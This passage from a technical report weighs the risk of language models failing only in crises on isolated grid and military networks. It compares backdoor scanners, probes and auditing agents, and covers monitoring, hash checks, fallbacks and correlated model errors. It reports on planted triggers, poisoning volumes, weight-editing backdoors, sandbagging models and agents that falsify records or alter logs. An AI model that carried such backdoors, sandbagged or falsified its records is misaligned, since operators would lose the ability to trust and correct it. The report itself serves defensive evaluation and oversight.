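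### Finding failures that nobody planted

Nobody seems to have used any of these methods to discover a crisis-only failure that wasn't planted, and some of them probably couldn't. Microsoft's scanner works by extracting poisoned examples from the model, and there are none to extract when the failure is accidental. Khilar's method needs a token that fine-tuning singled out.

Trigger searches sometimes find accidental weaknesses, which TrojAI's evaluators called natural Trojans. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may come to depend on the grass to recognise them. Clean models with such shortcuts caused false alarms throughout the programme. These alarms are errors for a security team looking for an attacker, but they may be useful to someone who relies on the model. A shortcut that links complete sensor readings with a healthy grid would matter a great deal in a blackout.

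Activation-matched fine-tuning doesn't depend on the model having memorised poisoned data. Haselhorst and colleagues also used it to look for political censorship in two Chinese models as released by their developers. Prompts on sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above normal for the Qwen model but only 0.9 for the DeepSeek one. The comparison can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour. The method ranked the relevant group of prompts first for the model that cheats on coding tasks, but researchers had taught that model to cheat through planted documents.

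Probes seem most likely to detect unplanted failures, because they respond to what a model is doing, regardless of how it came to do it. In *AgentDecept*, agents falsified things under pressure, without any planted trigger. But the probe could detect this only once the agents were in the situation that made them do it. The same is true of the self-preservation measure that researchers found to track harmful choices under threat.

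Failures caused by a blocked option may leave even less to find in advance. The model has no hidden rule about broken switching tools, and an inspector who gave it only working ones would see nothing unusual. A mistake such as treating missing readings as zero load could be even harder to find, because the model would be reasoning normally from a wrong number. These failures have to be found in a simulated crisis first, and inspection can then help explain what went wrong.

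### The methods compared

The detection figures in this table come from different models and tasks, so they don't rank the methods against each other.

| Method | Access needed | Must the trigger be present? | Detection | False alarms | Meaning-based triggers tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | No | 36 of 41 fixed-output and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models | No |
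| Weight comparison (Khilar) | Weights, original model, about five clean fine-tunes | No | 14 of 14; 0 of 8 when the attacker penalised the statistic | 0 of 6 clean models | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Activations, clean anchor model | No, but related prompts must be | Ranking score of 0.40 to 0.85, against 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order | No fixed rate, because a person judges the ranking | Yes |
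| Sleeper-agent probes (Anthropic) | Activations | Yes | AUROC above 99% | Depends on the threshold | No |
| Falsification probe (*AgentDecept*) | Activations | No trigger, but the agent must falsify something | 56.8%, or 18.9% at the stricter threshold | 2%, or 1% at the stricter threshold | Not applicable |
| Human audit, first phase (Taylor and colleagues) | Activations, weaker model for comparison | No | 1 of 2 sandbagging models | 3 of 3 honest models | No |
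| Auditing agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Chat, or raw text completion for the best tool | No | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured | Yes, for some behaviours |

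## Testing and monitoring a model on an isolated network

An operator who runs a model on an isolated network can keep the exact version that passed its tests and log everything the model does. But the operator loses the developer's monitoring, quick repairs and news of failures elsewhere. Isolation also does not protect against tampering before the model arrived, so some checks have to come before the transfer.

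### What the operator loses

A developer that hosts its own model can usually monitor for faults across all its customers. A fault that affects one request in a million may turn up somewhere every day. When a model runs on an isolated network, its developer learns of a fault only if local staff notice and report it.

Hosted models also tend to run behind live safety classifiers, programs that read requests and replies and flag or block the bad ones. A classifier can run on an isolated network too, but it doesn't change until somebody carries in a new one. It may also do less than a hosted one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that the safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, while the monitor on Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes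 for US national-security agencies, only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't read those scores, according to the order.

Repairs also take longer on an isolated network. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic learned of this and worked with the government and its partners to fix it. At an isolated site where staff ask about dangerous subjects only in an emergency, a refusal like that could appear only in a crisis. The staff would then have to write up the problem, clear the report for release and carry it off the site by hand.

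If changing the assistant's instructions didn't fix the failure, the developer would have to send a new model. According to the court, Anthropic can't update Claude like conventional software and has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. In the meantime, the operator can rewrite the assistant's instructions or remove one of its tools.

A developer that hosts a model can also switch it off for everyone after discovering a serious fault. On an isolated network, only the people on site can switch the model off, and they may not know about the fault.

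### What the operator gains

Isolation blocks some of the ways an outsider could send a trigger. For example, a phrase hidden in a web page can't reach an agent that has no web access. Isolation also keeps stolen data from leaving the network, so the planted agents that uploaded their users' credentials could not have completed the upload.

A crisis trigger can reach a model on an isolated network without anyone sending it. The grid assistant reads falling voltages from its sensors and gets the date from the system clock. Isolation therefore helps more against an attacker who wants to choose the moment than against one who is willing to wait for an emergency. Some text from outside also gets in through operators' notes, transferred files and maintenance laptops.

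The fixed model version is a more dependable benefit. A developer can change a hosted model or its classifiers at any time, whereas the weights on an isolated network stay the same until someone on site replaces them. If the grid assistant passed 3,000 crisis tests last year, those results still apply to the same weights today. They may not apply to the whole system, because a new switching tool or a shorter limit on the agent's record can change the agent's behaviour a great deal. Engineers will also have added lines and power stations to the grid since the vendor trained the model.

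The operator can also keep complete logs. At 30 kilobytes per request, including the reply and tool calls, the assistant's 365,000 requests over five years would take up about 11 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. An engineer who has the log, the weights and the settings can rerun a bad recommendation and look at the activations behind it. Customers of a hosted model usually can't do that. A separate machine should write the log, since some agents in experiments have altered records they could reach.

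Someone also has to read the assistant's replies. Suppose the assistant handles 200 requests a day, a reviewer reads ten of the replies, and a leaky backdoor spoils 0.6% of ordinary replies. The reviewer will come across a spoiled reply after about 17 days on average.

### Sharing records between sites

Staff at one site learn about crises very slowly. If each site has a crisis once every ten years on average, a single site has a 61% chance of having none in its first five years and a 37% chance of having none in ten. If 500 sites run the same model and share their records, they will have records of about 50 crises a year.

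| | One site alone | 500 sites sharing records |
|---|---|---|
| Crises per year | 0.1 | 50 |
| Average wait for the first failure, if the model fails in one crisis in five | 50 years | 5 weeks |
| Time to see 30 crises, which limit *f* to about 10% if all are clean | 300 years | 7 months |
| Time to see 300 crises, which limit *f* to about 1% if all are clean | 3,000 years | 6 years |

Sharing warnings doesn't help the sites that fail first. But if a warning goes out after the third failure, which would come within about four months, the other sites can avoid most of the seven further failures expected that year, provided they have a way to act on it.

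These figures assume that every site runs the same version. If the 500 sites are split equally among five versions, each version is used in only ten crises a year, and evidence about one may not apply to the others. Sites also have to report the crises in which the model did not fail, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from failures alone.

A useful report wouldn't need to include the full logs, which may be secret. It could fit on one sheet of paper that somebody can carry out of the building. It would identify the model version and the kind of emergency, and describe what the model recommended, what the staff did and how it turned out.

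### When one event strikes every site

Now suppose the crises all come from a single cause, such as a war or the collapse of a continental grid, which strikes all 500 sites together once every ten years. There are still 50 site crises a year on average, but sharing gives hardly any warning. The whole group has a 61% chance of seeing no crisis in five years, the same as a single site. When the event comes, a model that fails in one crisis in five will fail at about 100 sites on the same day.

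The 500 results would also be worth much less as evidence, because copies of one model tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If *r* is the correlation between the results at any two sites, then *n* results are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With 500 sites and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about ten. If all 500 sites came through the event without a failure, the upper limit on *f* would be about 26%, instead of the 0.6% that 500 independent crises would give. With a correlation of 1, the whole event counts as a single observation.

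Most groups of sites will face both local and shared crises. Reports of local crises arrive steadily, but they help with a shared crisis only if the model's inputs are similar in both. Somebody planting a failure to do as much damage as possible would have reason to trigger it with a crisis that hits every site at once, because sites would discover a failure triggered by local faults within weeks.

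Some shared crises reach sites at different times. Hospitals that COVID-19 reached early, for example, could have warned the others about the surge in sepsis alerts. For crises that reach every site at once, sites can pool the results of their drills instead.

### Claude on classified US networks

The most detailed public account of a language model running beyond its developer's reach comes from a legal dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two different laws.

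Under Secretary Emil Michael made the government's technical case in a four-page memo, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations. He also warned that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". A government court filing from March, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, referred to interference "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations". The evidence about interference during an operation is much clearer than the evidence about interference before one.

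Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (April 2026) states that once Claude is running in a classified system, the company can't monitor its use, change it or shut it down. It says there is "no back door or remote kill switch", and that Anthropic engineers with security clearance get access only if the Pentagon grants it. The company can influence the model only before deployment, and the government then tests each model for itself.

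The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that Anthropic undisputedly lacks access to deployed models and that the government had backed away from the main part of its risk assessment. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, leaving only the question of trust. The court held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

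In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, he had been willing to set aside the idea of a real-time kill switch and focus on the model's unpredictability (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

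On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely.

The evidence strongly favours Anthropic on the question of interference during an operation. The government's worry about changes made before delivery is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. The California court noted that the Pentagon had not explained why its own testing would miss a hidden bias. Research on backdoors has found that models with planted triggers can pass ordinary tests, which could explain why, but this is not evidence that Anthropic planted anything.

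Anthropic argues that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of fighting them in public. That is a fair point about the company's motives, but it doesn't apply to a rogue employee or a poisoned dataset the company doesn't know about.

### Keeping the developer connected

OpenAI announced a different arrangement on 28 February. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run for classified work only in the cloud, never on edge devices (computers in the field). OpenAI runs the safety classifiers and can update them. Its engineers with security clearance help the government, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". The contract allows use for all lawful purposes, with stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI argues that this arrangement protects those limits better than relying mainly on a usage policy,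 as it says other developers have done.

OpenAI's deployment runs in the cloud rather than on an isolated network, so it keeps several of the things that isolation removes. It is hard to judge how much it keeps, because OpenAI doesn't say how much classified material its staff can see or how fast they can respond to a fault. In a crisis, a site can't use the model if it loses its link to the cloud, and an update to the classifiers could block legitimate requests if the emergency is unlike any that OpenAI has tested. OpenAI also keeps some influence over the system, which is part of what Michael's memo objected to in Anthropic's case.

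Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other suppliers by 10 September, with the rest due to follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, the military's main platform for battlefield intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

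Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, were still unsure in late October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They argue that the military mostly rents its AI and so has limited ability to oversee it. After a migration, Claude's behavior in past emergencies is little help in predicting how its replacements will behave in the next one.

### Open models on isolated systems

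An operator can avoid depending on a distant developer by running an open-weight model. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that Palantir, a data-analysis company, introduced in June for US government agencies. The service runs Nvidia's open Nemotron models on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to unsecured networks. The agencies train the models on their own data, own the resulting weights and can keep refining them with feedback from live operations.

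The agency can then inspect the weights and compare them with a published original. But it also takes over the developer's job and has to supply its own classifiers, crisis tests and repairs.

Refining the model on site also gives up the benefit of a fixed version, because each round of training produces a new model and the old crisis test results may no longer hold. Almost all the feedback comes from ordinary days, so training on it could improve everyday answers while making emergency advice worse, and the usual scores wouldn't show it. Feedback can also be used to poison the model. In experiments, the credential-stealing backdoor became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The grid assistant handles 73,000 requests a year, so an insider would need to alter only 1.4% of a year's data to reach that number.

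| | Claude on classified networks | OpenAI's cloud agreement | Open model run by an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the requests | The government and its contractors | The government and, to an unstated extent, OpenAI's cleared staff | The agency |
| Live safety classifiers | A monitor that logs risk scores but can't intervene | OpenAI runs and updates them | The agency has to provide them |
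| Who can change the system | The government, by approving a new model | OpenAI, at least for the classifiers | The agency |
| Does the tested version stay fixed? | Yes, until someone replaces it | Not necessarily | Only if the agency stops refining it |

### Tampering before the transfer

An isolated network protects a model only after it arrives. Before then, the grid assistant's vendor might download a public model, buy fine-tuning examples from a contractor, store checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) in a cloud account, compress the final version to fit the control room's computers and send it on a drive. An attacker with access to any one of these steps could tamper with the model.

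Microsoft described two such routes in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Other Microsoft researchers showed that someone who can edit a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without retraining the model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the altered model behaves normally in standard safety tests, and that in one example a change of date triggered the backdoor. A compromised account, storage system or development pipeline could give an attacker the necessary access, so a model that an organisation builds for itself is also exposed. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

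Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning spreads changes across the weights, whereas this kind of edit makes large changes to a small part of them. Advanced AI agents could spot the edits when researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection required the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

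The comparison might also miss poisoned fine-tuning data, which would presumably change the weights broadly, just as clean data does. If someone tampered with the original model, the comparison won't reveal that either.

Updates deserve as much suspicion as the first delivery, because they are one of the few ways into an isolated network. They may be most dangerous during an emergency, when a vendor offers an urgent fix and staff are tempted to install it without the usual checks.

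### What hashes and signatures prove

A file hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of a model file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the delivered file's hash matches the vendor's, the files are identical.

This helps only if the vendor's hash is genuine. Someone who swaps the file on a drive can also swap a hash stored next to it, so the hash should arrive by another route. A digital signature is a stronger check. The vendor signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with the secret key and covers that exact file.

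Neither check tests how the model behaves. Suppose the contractor's examples teach the grid assistant to advise waiting when voltages collapse. The vendor doesn't notice the bad advice, trains the model on the examples, then hashes and signs the result. The operator's checks all pass because the operator received the same poisoned model that the vendor signed.

| Where the tampering happens | Would a hash or signature reveal it? |
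|---|---|
| In the training data | Not unless the vendor checks the data against a clean, signed copy |
| In the public model, before the vendor downloads it | Only if the publisher hashed or signed a clean copy and the vendor checks against that |
| In the vendor's checkpoint, before signing | No |
| In the file on its way to the site | Yes |
| In the file on the site's own disk | Yes, if the operator checks again |
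| In the running model's memory | No, although restarting from a checked file would remove it |

A valid signature doesn't prove that a version is safe to use. Someone who steals the vendor's secret key can sign anything, and the signature on a version the vendor has withdrawn will usually still check out. The staff at an isolated site may not know about the withdrawal.

Compressing a model changes its hash and alters its weights slightly throughout, which makes a comparison with another version harder to interpret. The vendor should therefore compare the full-size weights first, then hash, sign and test the compressed file that the control room will run.

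### Checks to complete before the transfer

Some work is much easier while the vendor, the internet and the strongest AI models are still within reach. Before the grid assistant goes onto its isolated network, the operator and the vendor should:

- Write down where the model came from, including the original model, each set of training data, each checkpoint and everyone who could change them.
- Compare the final weights with the original, have an advanced AI agent look for odd changes, and run whichever trigger scans suit the model. The control room probably won't have a model capable of the second job.
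- Put the model through the full set of crisis simulations, using the exact file, software and settings that the site will use, and save the replies for later comparison.
- Disconnect a test copy from the internet for a week. A licence check or a safety classifier that depends on the vendor's servers may stop working, and it is better to find that out before an emergency.
- Agree how the vendor will warn the site about a fault, who will answer at three in the morning, and how each side will prove its identity.
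- Copy the original weights, the test scenarios and the inspection tools onto the isolated network along with the model.

### Checks the operator must be able to run alone

After the transfer, the vendor may be unreachable for months, and perhaps most of all during a national emergency. The local staff therefore need to be able to do the following without help:

- Calculate the model file's hash every time the system starts, and compare it with a copy that the system itself can't alter.
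- Send the model a few hundred fixed requests each week, with the randomness in its replies turned off, and compare the answers with the saved ones. A sudden difference suggests that somebody has changed the software, the settings or the weights, though new hardware can also cause small differences.
- Repeat the crisis drills after any change to the instructions, the tools or the grid itself, as well as on a regular schedule.
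- Read a random sample of the logs, along with everything that the local classifier flags. Somebody by name has to be responsible for this.
- Cut off the assistant's access to its tools within a set time, from a switch that doesn't depend on the assistant or its server. The night shift should practise this too.
- Check an update as thoroughly as a new model before installing it, and go back to the previous version if it misbehaves.
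- Rerun an incident from the log, and write a report that is safe to send to the vendor and to other sites.

Few of these tasks need an AI researcher, but all of them take staff time, even in years when nothing goes wrong. A site that can't spare that time has the disadvantages of isolation without most of the benefits, because a model version that doesn't change and a complete log are useful only if someone checks them.

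## Deciding whether to deploy and what to keep as a fallback

Clean test results make it less likely that a model has a crisis-only failure, but they can't rule one out. The decision to deploy also depends on how much the model helps in a crisis and how well people would manage without it. In the invented control room, under plausible numbers, using the assistant in emergencies is better than keeping it out if the operators often fail by themselves, and worse if they usually succeed. Either way, the site needs a fallback that doesn't share the assistant's weaknesses, and a second language model may share many of them.

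### Combining two clean results

Suppose that before any checks, the grid operator puts the chance of a planted failure at 1%. A scan of the weights finds half of all planted failures, a crisis simulation finds 60%, and neither raises false alarms. The operator runs both checks, and neither finds a failure.

If the two methods miss failures independently, a planted failure gets past both with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A clean model always passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the assistant has a planted failure is now

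(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.2%

But the scan adds nothing if it misses everything the simulation misses. A planted failure then gets past both with a probability of 0.4, and the remaining chance is about 0.4%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to two models that check the same claim. If one errs 10% of the time and the other 5%, both err 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent and 5% of the time when their errors overlap completely.

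How much the methods' misses overlap depends on which failures each one finds. Suppose half of all planted failures are triggered by a fixed string and half by a situation, and the scan finds every string and no situations. Three different simulations could each find 60% of the failures overall. If a simulation finds 60% of each kind, its misses are independent of the scan's. If it finds every situation and a fifth of the strings, the two methods together miss nothing. If it finds every string and a fifth of the situations, the full 0.4% remains. An evaluator should therefore spend the next month of work on finding what the first method can't, even if another method has a higher overall detection rate.

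All of these inputs are judgements. There are no public cases of planted crisis triggers from which to calculate the 1%, so we have to estimate it from who could have changed the data or the weights and how much they would gain. The detection rates are about as uncertain, because researchers have measured them mostly on backdoors they planted themselves.

| Chance before checks | Scan finds | Simulation finds | Chance left if misses are independent | Chance left if misses overlap fully |
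|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 60% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 60% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 50% | 60% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 0% | 60% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.72% | 0.80% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.10% |

The answer is almost proportional to the starting chance, and two sensible people could easily disagree about that chance by a factor of ten. No scan has a published detection rate for a trigger that is itself a developing emergency, so the cautious choice is the 0% row.

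Assuming no false alarms makes little difference when both results are clean, but a large difference when one isn't. Microsoft's scanner, for example, could have a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. At that rate, if a scan finds half of all planted failures, an alarm would raise the chance that the model has one from 1% to only about 2%. The operator should therefore investigate the alarm before rejecting the model, for example by trying any candidate trigger the scan reports.

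### Weighing the harm against the benefit

Working without the assistant is dangerous too, so knowing there is a 0.4% chance of a planted failure isn't enough to decide whether to use it. FirstEnergy's operators had no AI in 2003, and they still failed to shed load in time.

As an invented example, suppose that operators working alone fail to prevent a wide blackout in 30% of load-shedding emergencies, mostly because they decide too late. With a working assistant they fail in 15%. With an assistant that gives bad advice they fail in 80%, since they sometimes notice that something is wrong. If *q* is the chance that the assistant fails in a given emergency, the chance of a wide blackout with the assistant is

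0.15 + 0.65 × *q*

This is lower than 30% as long as *q* is below about 23%.

A planted failure contributes at most 0.4 percentage points to *q*. Unplanted failures could contribute far more, because even after 300 clean crisis tests, the chance of at least one bad recommendation in an emergency with ten requests could be nearly 10%. Adding the two gives a *q* of about 10% and a blackout chance of 21.5%, well below the 30% for operators working alone. But if operators working alone fail in only 20% of emergencies, using the same assistant slightly raises the chance of a blackout, and *q* would have to be below 8% to justify using it.

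The decision therefore depends on how well the staff do by themselves, which the operator can measure in drills with and without the assistant. Telling a 30% failure rate from a 15% one with reasonable confidence takes about 120 drills of each kind. Telling 20% from 15% takes about 900 of each, more than most control rooms could run. An operator with a skilled staff may never find out whether the assistant helps them in an emergency, and in that case the burden of proof should probably be on those who want to deploy it.

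A fair comparison sets the language model against the best practical alternative, which might be a simple program that ranks districts by how much load each would shed. If staff using that program fail in 18% of emergencies, a language model that lowers the rate to 15% offers much less than it seemed to.

Planted failures should count for more than they do in this formula. An attacker can wait for the worst moment, or cause the emergency, and the same weights may be running in many control rooms. If 20 neighbouring grids go down together, none of them can help the others restart, so the harm is more than 20 times that of a single blackout. An operator who counts such an event as ten times worse per site should multiply the planted part of the risk by ten. With a 0.4% chance of a planted failure, that part rises from 0.26 to the equivalent of 2.6 percentage points of ordinary blackout risk.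 This is still less than the unplanted part in the example, so more crisis tests would help more here than another scan. With 3,000 clean tests, the unplanted part of *q* falls to about 1%.

The operator can also use the assistant for maintenance plans and routine alarm summaries but not for load shedding. This gives up the assistant's benefit in an emergency but avoids most of the risk. Some risk remains because a misleading routine summary can shape what staff believe in an emergency soon afterward.

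### Fallbacks and their costs

An assistant that only advises is safer than one that acts, but waiting for an operator to confirm each step takes time. Confirming ten switching steps at 30 seconds each takes five minutes, half of the ten minutes that NERC allowed FirstEnergy. Confirmation also protects the grid only if the operator can tell good advice from bad, and requests can arrive faster than people can answer them, as in Waymo's backlog. One compromise is to let the assistant act alone on steps that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting factories that have agreed to interruptions in return for cheaper power, and to require confirmation for the rest. The drawback is that a bad command to a factory takes effect before anyone sees it.

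Engineers can also put limits outside the model. A separate program between the assistant and the circuit breakers can reject any command that cuts off a hospital or disconnects more than a set amount of load. This program works even if someone has poisoned the model's weights, because it doesn't rely on them. Engineers have to keep its rules up to date as the grid changes, and it may block the right action in an emergency nobody foresaw. Rejecting a command can also lead an agent to break rules, so the assistant needs an approved way to report the rejection and no other route to the breakers.

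Such limits don't block advice to wait, because waiting doesn't violate any of them. A timer can cover this gap by handing control to a simpler system if a dangerous overload lasts five minutes and nobody has acted.

That simpler system could be a set of relays that disconnect districts in a fixed order when the voltage drops too far. According to NERC, this kind of automatic load shedding would probably have contained the 2003 blackout. The relays cost money to install and test, and they might cut off 2,000 megawatts when 1,500 would have been enough, or trip when there was no need. They are a real backup only if they measure the voltage themselves and don't depend on the assistant's server, network or power supply.

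Staff who can work without the AI are the most flexible fallback, but they need regular practice. If each of a control room's 20 operators spends one day a quarter on a drill without the assistant, the drills take 80 working days a year. Without this practice their skills will probably fade, which distorts the decision about whether to deploy. If the failure rate of unaided staff rises from 30% to 50% after several years with the assistant, the formula assigns the assistant a higher value than before, even though a crash of its server would now do more damage. The site's operator should keep the original rate on file and compare later drill results with it.

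Finally, the staff need a tested way to withdraw the assistant during a crisis. Besides an off switch, they need a list of warning signs, written in advance, such as advice to wait while an overload grows, or a reading in the assistant's summary that doesn't match the one on the wall. The switching software, not the assistant, should keep a plain record of which districts are already disconnected, so that whoever takes over doesn't have to reconstruct it.

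In the example, withdrawing a working assistant raises the chance of a blackout from 15% to 30%, so withdrawal is worthwhile only once the staff think there is more than a 23% chance that the assistant is failing. If a confused handover raises the chance of a blackout without the assistant to 40%, that threshold rises to 38%. A well-rehearsed handover therefore lets the staff act sooner, on weaker evidence.

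### Why two models may fail together

A grid operator might hope to use a second model as the backup. The main problem is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a part and its backup, as happened to FirstEnergy's two alarm servers. Engineers can make a simple estimate of this risk by assuming that some share of each part's failures has a common cause. If each of two parts fails on 1% of occasions, and a tenth of those failures come from shared causes, both fail about 0.1% of the time, ten times the rate for independent parts.

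Language models may make the same errors because they are trained on similar text, by similar methods and, sometimes, on each other's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same answer when both are wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated connection. When both models in a pair were wrong, pairs of more accurate models tended to agree more often than pairs of weaker ones.

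Voting among models is less useful when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

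Forecasts show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, it is usually 0.1 to 0.3. By the survey statisticians' correction, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.2 as about 2.1. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may differ, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives no reason to expect their errors to be less correlated.

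Choosing models from different developers helps a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its activations with a probe. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula for the rate at which both err explains why:

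both err = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *r* is the correlation. A more diverse second model lowers *r*, but the total may not fall if that model is also less accurate.

If the grid assistant and a second model each gave bad advice in 10% of emergencies, both would be wrong in 1% of emergencies if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.26, both would be wrong in 3.3%. The second model would then expose about two-thirds of the first one's failures, which makes it worth having. But exactly one of the two would be wrong in another 13% of emergencies, and the staff would have minutes to decide which. If the vendor fine-tuned both models on the same poisoned drills, they could fail together every time.

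An operator can look for some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a claim and its opposite in separate questions. In the control room, the claims might be that disconnecting a district would relieve an overloaded line, and that it would not. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the rate at which both models accept both claims is a minimum for their rate of shared errors. A low rate doesn't show that shared errors are rare, because the test misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

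None of these experiments involved an emergency, so their numbers are best treated as a reason not to assume independence and to prefer the relays, which have no training data to share, as the final fallback.

### What the rules require

The latest public version of the main US policy on autonomous weapons seems to be the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt, and an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. Changes to a system already in service require further tests. An autonomous weapon that needed senior approval needs it again if its algorithms, missions or operating environment change substantially.

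These requirements have gaps. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to a model that summarises intelligence or runs a military base's power supply. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, which is when a crisis-only failure is most likely to appear. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, points out that testing once had to "ensure" that systems work as expected but now only has to "provide sufficient confidence". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive lacks specific protocols for testing AI, although the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems.

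The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum also applies to AI beyond weapons. It requires national-security AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This comes close to a requirement to test for crises. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system they depend on, so the government must control the means of withdrawing a model mid-crisis.

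A written requirement doesn't guarantee that a project will meet it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. A load-shedding assistant would probably qualify. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance. It also requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate, and a way for people to stop the system safely. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security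 purposes.

Those duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as those in critical infrastructure, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

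The electricity sector already has a more practical rule, though it wasn't written for AI. NERC's reliability standard EOP-008 requires North American grid operators to plan for losing their main control centre. The backup must not depend on the main centre, and operators must test the plan every year by timing the switch and running on the backup for at least two continuous hours. A site could run the same test by switching off its assistant once a year, timing the handover and working without it for two hours.

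None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate for a crisis. The AI Act comes closest, but it leaves the threshold to the provider. So the grid operator has to choose its own limit, and should do so before seeing the test results.

### What should reopen the decision

The decision to deploy rests on a particular model, a particular grid and a particular staff, and all three change. The operator should look at it again when:

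- Anyone changes the assistant's weights, instructions or tools, or the length of the record it can read.
- New lines, power stations or emergency plans mean that a future crisis would look different from the simulated ones.
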